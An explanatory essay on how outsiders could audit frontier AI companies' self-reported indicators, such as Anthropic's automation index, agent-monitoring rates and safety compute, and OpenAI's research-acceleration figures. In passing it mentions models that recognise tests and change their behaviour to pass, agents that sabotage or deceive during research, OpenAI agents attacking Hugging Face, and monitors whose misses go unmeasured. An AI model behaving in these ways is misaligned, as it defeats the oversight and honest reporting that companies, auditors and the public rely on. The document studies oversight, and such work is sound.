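# Independent auditors and the internal indicators of frontier AI companies: what access would require and what stands in the way

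## What internal indicators are and why outsiders want to check them

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 some of them began to publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, how closely they monitor the AI systems running on their own computers, how they divide their computing power, and how well their newest models predict text. These figures bear on how fast AI is improving and how well its makers control it. Almost all are self-reported. An audit regime would let independent outsiders check them against the companies' own records.

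Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an example of an internal indicator on 17 September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

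Nobody can recompute the 26% figure without those records. A reader who doubts it cannot draw and rate a fresh sample of tasks, or test how much the share would change under a slightly stricter rule for what counts as leading. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-produced work carries a risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether the figure is right, too high, or too low.

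### The terms

The 26% is an internal indicator, meaning a figure computed from a company's non-public records that describes how it builds, uses or oversees AI. A standardised indicator is an internal indicator with a written definition that every company applies in the same way, so that values can be compared across companies. The published figures are not yet standardised. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, the company's chief scientist proposed that all developers report log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text held back from training, where lower is better. But OpenAI computed its own values on its internal code, which other developers do not have, and OpenAI acknowledges in the post that different test texts and training data make comparison between companies difficult.

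A benchmark score describes a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks, not the company that built it. Its great advantage over an internal indicator is that anybody with access to the model and the tasks can run the test again. But benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most consist of tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and much real work is none of these. Even within that range, the measurements can be imprecise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of programming task a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

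Evaluation is the broader term. An evaluator usually gives an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses to find out what the system can do or to catch it misbehaving. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also counts assessments of a company's safety protocols as evaluations. An evaluator may work for the company itself.

An audit needs an outsider, agreed criteria and a stated conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, which is the confidence that the conclusion deserves given what the auditor saw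 and tested. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. Knowing that a company was audited is therefore not very informative without knowing the level. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level, want the leading companies to reach the second soon, and regard the third and fourth as not yet feasible.

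### Testing a model and auditing a company

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group that became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of the model. It did similar work on Anthropic's Claude. Some observers took this work for an audit, but METR said that it should not be considered to have audited either model. It described the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, or a research collaboration. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering its findings when deciding whether to release a model. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task), and they never had the final version that OpenAI released.

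More access to the model would have fixed only that last defect. Even a perfect test of a released model would leave most internal indicators unchecked, because they depend on facts that are not in the model.

A company's most capable models are often unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three such models at Anthropic, known to METR by code names, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Including them changed the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, which is a question of public interest. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's assessment at the company gave 1.9 times, which was higher because METR had included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The confidence interval around METR's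 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error. More importantly, an outsider testing the public models could not have known whether the unreleased ones were on the old trend, above it or below it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford making a stronger claim, that the acceleration becomes visible only when the internal models are counted. That seems to go too far, since the published 1.7 already shows a marked acceleration without the newest internal models.

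Outsiders have just as little access to records of what AI agents do. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company's logs record what they did and which actions its monitors blocked. Outsiders can test the same model, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to know whether such results hold in other settings. Evaluators also worry that models recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Serious harm can also come from systems that no customer has used, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation. They call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about the risk of the whole from one component examined in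 isolation.

Testers can learn even less about how a company uses its compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. They could not determine what share of Anthropic's compute went to safety research by examining Claude. The company has published that share for a single week in July 2026, and only its allocation ledger could show whether that week was typical.

Anthropic makes the same distinction. According to its *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks show a lot about what AI systems can do, but they cannot show how much those systems speed up AI development, and learning that requires direct evidence from inside the companies. An auditor will still want to run tests, but as one kind of evidence among several.

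### Six steps from a figure to a decision

Six things have to happen for an outside check to be useful, and the 2026 attempts had problems with nearly all of them.

1. *Define the indicator.* Somebody has to write down what counts, who rates it and over what period. In informal Slack polls Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and because a faster employee does not make an equally faster company.
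2. *Keep the records.* An auditor can recompute only what the company has stored. If it deletes its agent logs after a month, nobody can ever check last year's figure.
3. *Admit the auditor.* The auditor needs records, systems and people. When OpenAI agreed terms with four outside assessors in November, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported.
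4. *Test the figure.* This means recomputing it, sampling the records behind it and comparing it with evidence of other kinds, all of which takes time. Three outside researchers who investigated a security incident at OpenAI over the summer had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that the volume of material forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they themselves rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.
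5. *Report the conclusion.* Readers need to know what the auditor checked, what it found and how sure it is. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the main conclusions appear freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
6. *Act on it.* A company may correct its figure, tighten a safeguard or hold back a model; a customer, an insurer or a regulator may insist that it does. METR's early pilots had nothing at this end at all.

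The order of these steps matters. If a figure is badly defined, an auditor with every record behind it will confirm a number that means little, and a sound conclusion does not help the public if the company may keep it secret. The steps also depend on different people. A company can keep good records and give auditors access on its own, but it needs its competitors to adopt a common definition, and it can hardly bind itself to consequences that it is free to drop.

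### The year 2026 and the argument it left

In January Brundage and colleagues published their proposal for frontier AI auditing. On 8 May METR released a critical review of an Anthropic risk report. In July OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Anthropic's 26% figure followed on 17 September. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document that includes a promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November, and OpenAI's perplexity figures came out later that month.

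People who want outside checks argue first that the companies have an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that report on their own safety as "grading their own homework", and note that the practice has a chequered record in other industries. They think publishing more would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors already work under that constraint, reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion the public can rely on. Several contributors to the paper also have an interest in the matter, because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors.

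METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide some evidence for this argument. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated AI research was low, but METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered largely uninformative because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. In November, METR reviewed the next such report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development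 amid slowdown calls, research group says*). This shows that a competent outsider with the same records can reach a less comfortable conclusion than the company did. It does not prove concealment, and METR admits that much of what it saw can be interpreted in several ways.

Checked figures could also help AI companies keep to shared limits on development, because a company that stops at a limit has to believe its rivals' numbers. About 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support the development of tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in a statement described by Jack Clark, a newsletter writer and Anthropic co-founder. OpenAI has proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

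The Trump administration supports voluntary reporting and has encouraged the companies to police themselves. The case for this approach is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. Anthropic invited METR in without any law requiring it to. OpenAI published its perplexity values even though, by its own account, they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and frequent critic, thanked it for doing so, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The methods are also new. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards yet exist for assessors who work inside a company, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements and share what it learns. A legal mandate written now might well lock in procedures that everyone would want to change within a year.

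Kokotajlo nevertheless wants mandates. He told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to their evaluators. This seems the more serious consideration, because under a voluntary system the company decides which figures an outsider may check and how much of the evidence the public may see. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He still defends them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

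## The indicators that have been proposed

### Anthropic's three measurements

Anthropic's 26% figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, one of three measurements in the September post. The other two cover the oversight of AI agents and how compute is divided. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on a slower pace of development, which is a good reason to record them beforehand.

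To compute the index, Anthropic rates the tasks in its work records on a scale developed by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Claude does most of the rating. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. Anthropic calls AL4 "leads". At AL5, as Mint explains, a system would identify a problem, decide what work it called for, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic found no measured area of its work at that level.

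In August, more than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above and 26% was rated AL4. Roughly two-thirds was therefore at AL3, just below the threshold for the headline index. If Claude had rated one in ten of those tasks a level higher, the index would have been about 32%, so small rating errors can change it considerably. Having so many tasks at AL3 also affects the trend, because one better model can move a whole class of them to AL4 at once. The rise from under 1% in February does not mean that Claude contributed twenty-six times as much in August.

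Even with perfect ratings, the index would leave out work that nobody wrote down and the quality of the results. A share of tasks is also a poor guide to influence, since Claude could lead hundreds of routine jobs while people make the few decisions that determine what the next model will be. Epoch AI has tried to deal with this by dividing an AI company's work into more than 60 separate tasks. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, this is meant to avoid mistaking the automation of single operations for the replacement of a researcher.

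Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three variables in Anthropic's measurement of oversight: coverage, the share of agent actions that a monitor checks; latency, how long the check takes; and escalation rate, how often the monitor passes something on for closer review. The data are logs from the company's most-used internal platform, where the roughly 30,000 agents were running in August. An online monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds, so coverage was 100%. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked more than 21,000.

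A separate offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and around 50 reach a human. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one to two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. That is hard to reconcile with the count of about a billion decisions a month, because each transcript would then contain only a handful of decisions, very few for agents that work on long tasks. Perhaps the offline monitor covers more systems than the count of decisions does, or one task produces many transcripts. An auditor would have to resolve this discrepancy before relying on either rate.

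None of these numbers measures how much misbehaviour the monitors miss. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is poor, and a monitor with full coverage can still misjudge what it reads. Testing a monitor requires deliberately making an agent misbehave and counting how often the monitor catches it. The rates also count trivial and serious blocks equally. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that agents rarely misbehave individually, but that the consequences of a single decision could grow as automation increases.

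For the compute measurement, Anthropic calculated how much of the computing power it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety. Safety work included alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation. It received about 6% of the compute for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven AI R&D. Anthropic calls these conservative estimates. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

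The 6% is a share of Anthropic's R&D compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers, and it covers a much wider category of safety work than monitoring. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead said that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went toward safety monitoring. Irtafax reports that monitoring at OpenAI can consume about 20% of the computing power of the work being monitored, so a company could change its safety share considerably just by deciding whether to count monitoring. Evaluation is also hard to classify, because a company has commercial reasons as well to find out what its models can do.

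### OpenAI's research-acceleration reports

OpenAI has published two reports on how AI affects its own research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* came out on 6 September 2026. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which followed on 18 November, is fuller and groups its measures into research inputs, the research process and outputs. OpenAI wants all developers to be required to publish such figures.

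The most informative measure is the success rate of coding agents on real research tasks. OpenAI estimates how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agent completed it on its own. For tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The success rates behind these averages varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of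 two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

With such a spread, the average depends heavily on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose that agents did only two kinds of job, monitoring training runs and writing code for running models, in equal numbers. Their overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers then gave them four monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate would rise to 68%, even though the agents had improved at neither. OpenAI itself warns that part of the improvement may reflect changes in the tasks that researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The average could also understate improvement, if researchers respond to better agents by giving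 them harder work. An auditor could hold the mix of tasks fixed at its March proportions and recompute the October figure, provided that OpenAI has kept the records by type of task.

A success rate also depends on which tasks are counted as successes. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September data showed that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. If many of the uncertain cases were failures, the true rate was lower than the charts suggest. The November figures are a better basis because they cover tasks that agents finished on their own, but somebody still has to judge that a task is finished. Some OpenAI researchers complained in the same report of "AI slop", poor output that they had to review closely before building on it.

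Agent spending is simpler to compute. OpenAI takes each researcher's use of agents and values it at API list prices, the rates that outside developers pay to use its models through software. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, describes a chart on which the median researcher's daily figure stays near zero in February, reaches about $150 in June and then climbs steeply from late July. The later values are these:

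| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile, per day | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's conclusion that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead holds from September to October, when the ratio between the two rows rose from about 7 to nearly 10. But the gap was already more than tenfold in mid-August, as Fortune (2026) noted at the time, so the trend is less clear than OpenAI's conclusion suggests. List prices also differ from OpenAI's own costs. More fundamentally, spending measures use rather than results, and an agent that works for a day without making progress costs at least as much as one that solves the problem.

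OpenAI also reports its agents' running time in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous running. The September report gave 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour across the research organisation. In June the agents' total was still below the human total, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The November report gave 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, up from 0.5 in May. The 5.7 figure is per calendar day, weekends included, so it is not directly comparable with 3.1. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, it equals about 8 per working day, which means growth since August was faster than the two figures suggest. The Rundown AI objects that the earlier figure counted people in research support roles as researchers, and that running time doesn't measure how much useful research the agents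 produce.

The number of experiments per active experimenter comes closer to measuring output. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI observes that the increase coincided with wider adoption of Codex, its coding agent, and with more available compute. Either could have caused it, and researchers with more compute would run more experiments even without agents.

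OpenAI's measure of effort by research area counts documented workweeks. Between January and September, the total for Safety and Alignment rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any major area. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work, and says that growth sped up after the July attack on Hugging Face. The count depends on what researchers document, and people who work on safety have good reason to document more after such an incident. The 77% also cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6%, because the first is a growth rate of human effort and the second is a share of compute in a single week.

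Finally, OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some described ideas they developed in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. The testimony is limited, and nobody can check it against a log of who thought of what. But it bears directly on the kind of work that most people expect to be automated last, which spending and running time do not measure.

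### The pace of progress itself

Agents could do much of a company's research without its models improving any faster. To measure the pace of improvement directly, OpenAI uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, by this measure, the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates from late 2024. OpenAI has since proposed log-perplexity as a further measure of output.

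The corresponding estimate for Anthropic is far higher. METR's central conclusion in November, as thezvi summarises it, was that capabilities there are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to AI R&D probably accounts for most of the acceleration. These estimates are not enough to conclude that Anthropic is speeding up and OpenAI hardly at all, because the baselines differ and OpenAI's baseline period overlaps with the period being compared with it, which will tend to shrink any difference between the two periods.

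Acceleration is also one of the few indicators to which a company has attached a formal threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and it must be plausible that the automation of research caused the change, rather than growth in compute or other inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's public share offering, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

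The estimate of pace is close to the threshold and its interval extends well to both sides, so the data do not show whether the first condition is met. The condition about cause seems even harder to assess, because Anthropic's compute and staff have grown along with its use of agents, and no record of model performance can separate their effects. An auditor would need the company's internal history of what produced each improvement.

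### GovAI's fourteen metrics

The two companies chose their own measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had proposed a wider list of 14 metrics in March 2026, well before the September reports. The paper considers both the extent of automation and its effect on the "oversight gap", the difference between the amount of oversight that AI research needs and the amount it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people have time to review. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave logs that human researchers do not, and people who no longer write routine code may have more time for checking.

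Five of the metrics require experiments:

- performance on tests of AI R&D skills, such as software engineering, replicating papers and choosing which ideas to try;
- controlled comparisons on such tasks of AI systems alone, people alone, and people working with AI;
- oversight red-teaming, in which testers instruct an AI system to sabotage research and record the percentage of its actions that the company's monitors detect;
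- misalignment evaluations, which look for such behaviour as sabotage or cheating on a task to get a better score;
- compute efficiency, the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score.

The skills tests are cheap and already common, but METR (2026) observed in July that few of them include a measure of how well a person would do given enough time, and that many of the problems do not resemble frontier research. An AI system may solve textbook problems yet be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimised. METR also considers it very difficult to run an experiment that accurately estimates how much AI helps researchers. Compute efficiency tracks progress more directly, but does not identify its cause. Red-teaming would test the monitors, which Anthropic's oversight figures do not do. It measures whether the company would catch a saboteur, but not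 how likely its models are to become one. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate, because the testers need a safe replica of the company's working environment.

Two metrics come from surveys. One records how researchers use AI and how much faster they think it makes them. It is easy to run, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both done something like it. In March, according to the news site gentic.news, the median of 130 research staff at Anthropic estimated that a model called Mythos Preview gave them about four times their normal output. OpenAI asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

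Another OpenAI poll asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have the company's newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Twenty-seven chose the new model. The question closely resembles the "High" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, which Chan and colleagues quote: an effect equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that nearly everyone in the poll would place the model above that threshold. But the sample is very small, and Chan and colleagues warn that staff may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it.

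The other survey metric concerns high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run, how to divide compute between teams or when to release a model. The people who sign off on each decision would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged, and how they oversaw the AI's work. A company would have to define which decisions count. Staff might also understate AI's role, because admitting that they approved a machine's proposal can be embarrassing.

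Three metrics draw on day-to-day research work. Time-tracking software could classify what is on researchers' screens and report the median share of time they spend on each activity. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI output would be strong evidence of automation, though the software cannot record how carefully researchers review. Oversight retrospectives would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and compute the proportion with defects at each level of human review. This metric comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, and it takes the most effort. The third metric is a count of subversion incidents, graded by severity, in which AI systems tried to sabotage or deceive during real work. An increase may mean worse behaviour or better detection, and the count will miss systems that hide well.

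The remaining four use organisational records. Personnel files provide headcount by team and some measure of how performance varies between researchers. A fall in headcount could mean that AI is replacing people or that money is short. The distribution of compute shows how much goes to training, experiments, the company's own use of its models, and customers. Chan and colleagues would treat a rise in internal use relative to customer use as a sign of automation. Anthropic's safety share comes from the same records but does not show this shift.

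The capital share of R&D spending is an accounting ratio:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute for one larger training run, the share rises to 86% without any further automation. The fourth indicator is a list of what AI systems may do with and without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. The company has to make these decisions anyway, so it only needs to write them down. Practice may differ from the list if people approve requests without reading them.

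Chan and colleagues grade each metric by sensitivity and use the grades to suggest who should see it. Skills tests and staff surveys rank low, and companies may publish the results voluntarily, at least when they are flattering. The use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the distribution of compute rank highest, because they would reveal a company's strategy and resources to its rivals. They recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems for these two metrics, as well as for subversion incidents and capital share, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Auditors could also receive figures that the public does not. Independent researchers can meanwhile estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, and develop survey questions and time-tracking tools for companies to use.

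This division seems sensible, but it leaves the public with the weakest evidence. Defect rates, subversion incidents and permission lists bear most directly on whether people still control the research, but all rank as moderately to highly sensitive. Chan and colleagues concede that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

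### CSET's list

A July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, had covered some of the same topics with people from frontier developers, government, academia and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), lists 14 indicators under three headings and marks which are easy to collect now and which would be especially valuable.

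Under broad capabilities, Toner and colleagues list long tasks, "messy" tasks with vague goals and no clear test of success, and the ability to learn new facts and skills while working. They consider all three valuable, but only the first is easy to measure. Under benchmarks for AI R&D, they list levels of work that rise from engineering through experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warn that there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest watching how quickly AI systems move from each level to the next.

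The seven indicators under the last heading come from inside the companies:

- the distribution of R&D spending;
- employment patterns, such as a switch from hiring junior engineers to hiring research scientists;
- the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI;
- the kinds of task that make up AI R&D, and whether people keep finding new ones that resist automation;
- the gap between the best internal model and the best public one;
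- measurements of research progress, such as the fall in compute needed to reach a given training loss;
- the impressions of researchers.

Toner and colleagues consider delegated tasks, progress measurements and researchers' impressions especially valuable, and the last two easy to collect. The companies' autumn reports contain some information on all three. Toner and colleagues also consider the gap between internal and public models easy to report, since a company only has to disclose which models it is using internally and when it released equivalent ones. Unlike benchmarks, which can give early warning, these internal indicators show automation only after it has taken place.

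The workshop also suggested that people may interpret the same indicator differently even with better data. Some participants expected rapid progress towards full automation and others an early plateau, and they started from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who expects a plateau could accept an automation index of 60% and still argue that the other 40% is what matters. Chan and colleagues make the related point that if a single human activity is the bottleneck for the whole process, automating it would barely move the metrics but could speed up progress dramatically.

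The table below sets the published indicators beside the main proposals that would fill their gaps.

| Indicator | Source records | Published or proposed by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Slack messages and other work documents | Published by Anthropic | Claude does most of the rating, and much of the work lies just below the AL4 line |
| Coverage, latency and escalation rate of agent monitoring | Agent and monitor logs | Published by Anthropic | No measure of what the monitors miss |
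| Safety share of R&D compute | Compute allocation records | Published by Anthropic | One week of data; disputable boundary of "safety" |
| Agent success by task length | Agent task records and estimates of human time | Published by OpenAI | Changes with the tasks that researchers delegate |
| Agent spending and agent-workdays | Usage records, API list prices and running time | Published by OpenAI | Measures use, whether or not it was productive |
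| Workweeks by research area | Documented staff effort | Published by OpenAI | Changes with how much staff document |
| Speed-up in capabilities | Benchmark results, including those of unreleased models | Published by METR for Anthropic; related index from OpenAI | Wide uncertainty; cause hard to establish |
| Staff views on productivity | Survey answers | Published by both companies | Subjective; some very small samples |
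| Detection rate in oversight red-teaming | Staged sabotage attempts and monitor logs | Proposed by Chan and colleagues | Does not show how often models would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Surveys at sign-off | Proposed by Chan and colleagues | Staff may understate the role of AI |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Samples of code and analyses, with review histories | Proposed by Chan and colleagues | Companies may define a defect differently |
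| Capital share of R&D spending | Financial accounts | Proposed by Chan and colleagues | Rises with any large purchase of compute |
| Gap between internal and public models | Dates of internal use and of release | Proposed by Toner and colleagues | A company may delay a release for unrelated reasons |

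## Making an indicator mean the same thing at every company

In June 2024 Google's engineers reported that AI accounted for about half of the characters in their colleagues' code. They divided the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. That October the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. AI's share is unlikely to have halved over one summer, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Anthropic uses a third measure. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. A suggestion that a programmer accepts and deletes a minute later may add to Google's character count but not to a count of merged code.

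Even if an auditor confirmed that these three percentages were exact, nobody could tell from them whether Anthropic's programmers rely on AI more than Google's do.

### What a definition has to settle

A standardised indicator needs written rules on at least seven points. The published figures show how much each one can affect the indicator's value, though most look clerical.

| Part of the definition | What it settles | Example |
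|---|---|---|
| Unit | What one countable item is | A typed character, a line of merged code or a task |
| Denominator | The total from which the company takes the share | Anthropic's 6% for safety is a share of R&D compute, which omits the compute that serves customers |
| Weighting | Whether large items count for more than small ones | Anthropic reports AI-led work as a share of tasks, whatever their importance |
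| Time window | The period, and how often the company repeats the count | Anthropic's compute figure covers one week in July |
| Exclusions | What the count leaves out | OpenAI's September success charts left out uncertain outcomes |
| Rater | Who classifies the items, and by what instructions | Claude does most of the rating for Anthropic's automation index |
| Revision | When the rules may change, and what then happens to older values | OpenAI may replace the text on which it tests its base models |

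Weighting tasks by hours can greatly change AI's measured share of the work. Suppose a company records 100 research tasks in a month and AI leads 26 of them. If each AI-led task takes 2 hours and each of the other 74 takes 6, AI has led 26% of the tasks but only 52 of the 496 hours, or about 10%. If the AI-led tasks took 6 hours and the others 2, the share by hours would be about 51%. Both measures are correct in either case, and a company that can choose between them after counting will probably choose the result it prefers.

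The time a person would need without AI is a better weight than the hours a task actually took. The AI-led tasks may be short because AI led them. If a definition used actual hours, the measured share of automation would fall whenever agents became faster, which makes no sense for an indicator meant to warn of automation. Suppose a person working without AI would have needed 6 hours for each of the 100 tasks. Weighted by that unaided time, the AI-led share is again 26%. However, somebody has to estimate unaided time, and the estimates become less certain as fewer people do such work without AI.

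The boundary of a category matters just as much. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for R&D in a week. Six serve safety research alone, and another 10 serve both safety and ordinary product development, as evaluations often do. The safety share is 6% on a narrow definition and 16% on a broad one. A compromise that counts half of the shared work gives 11% but hides the gap between the two definitions. Publishing the 6 and the 10 separately would be more useful, because readers could then compare companies using whichever rule they preferred. Companies can handle weighting the same way, by reporting both the number of tasks and their estimated length.

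Instructions to the rater are harder to standardise. Two careful raters could disagree about where AL3, with its close human direction, ends and AL4 begins, and AI raters from rival companies might disagree systematically. Examination boards deal with this by attaching marked scripts to the marking scheme. A shared indicator would similarly need a set of real or realistic tasks with agreed ratings, on which every company's rater could practise.

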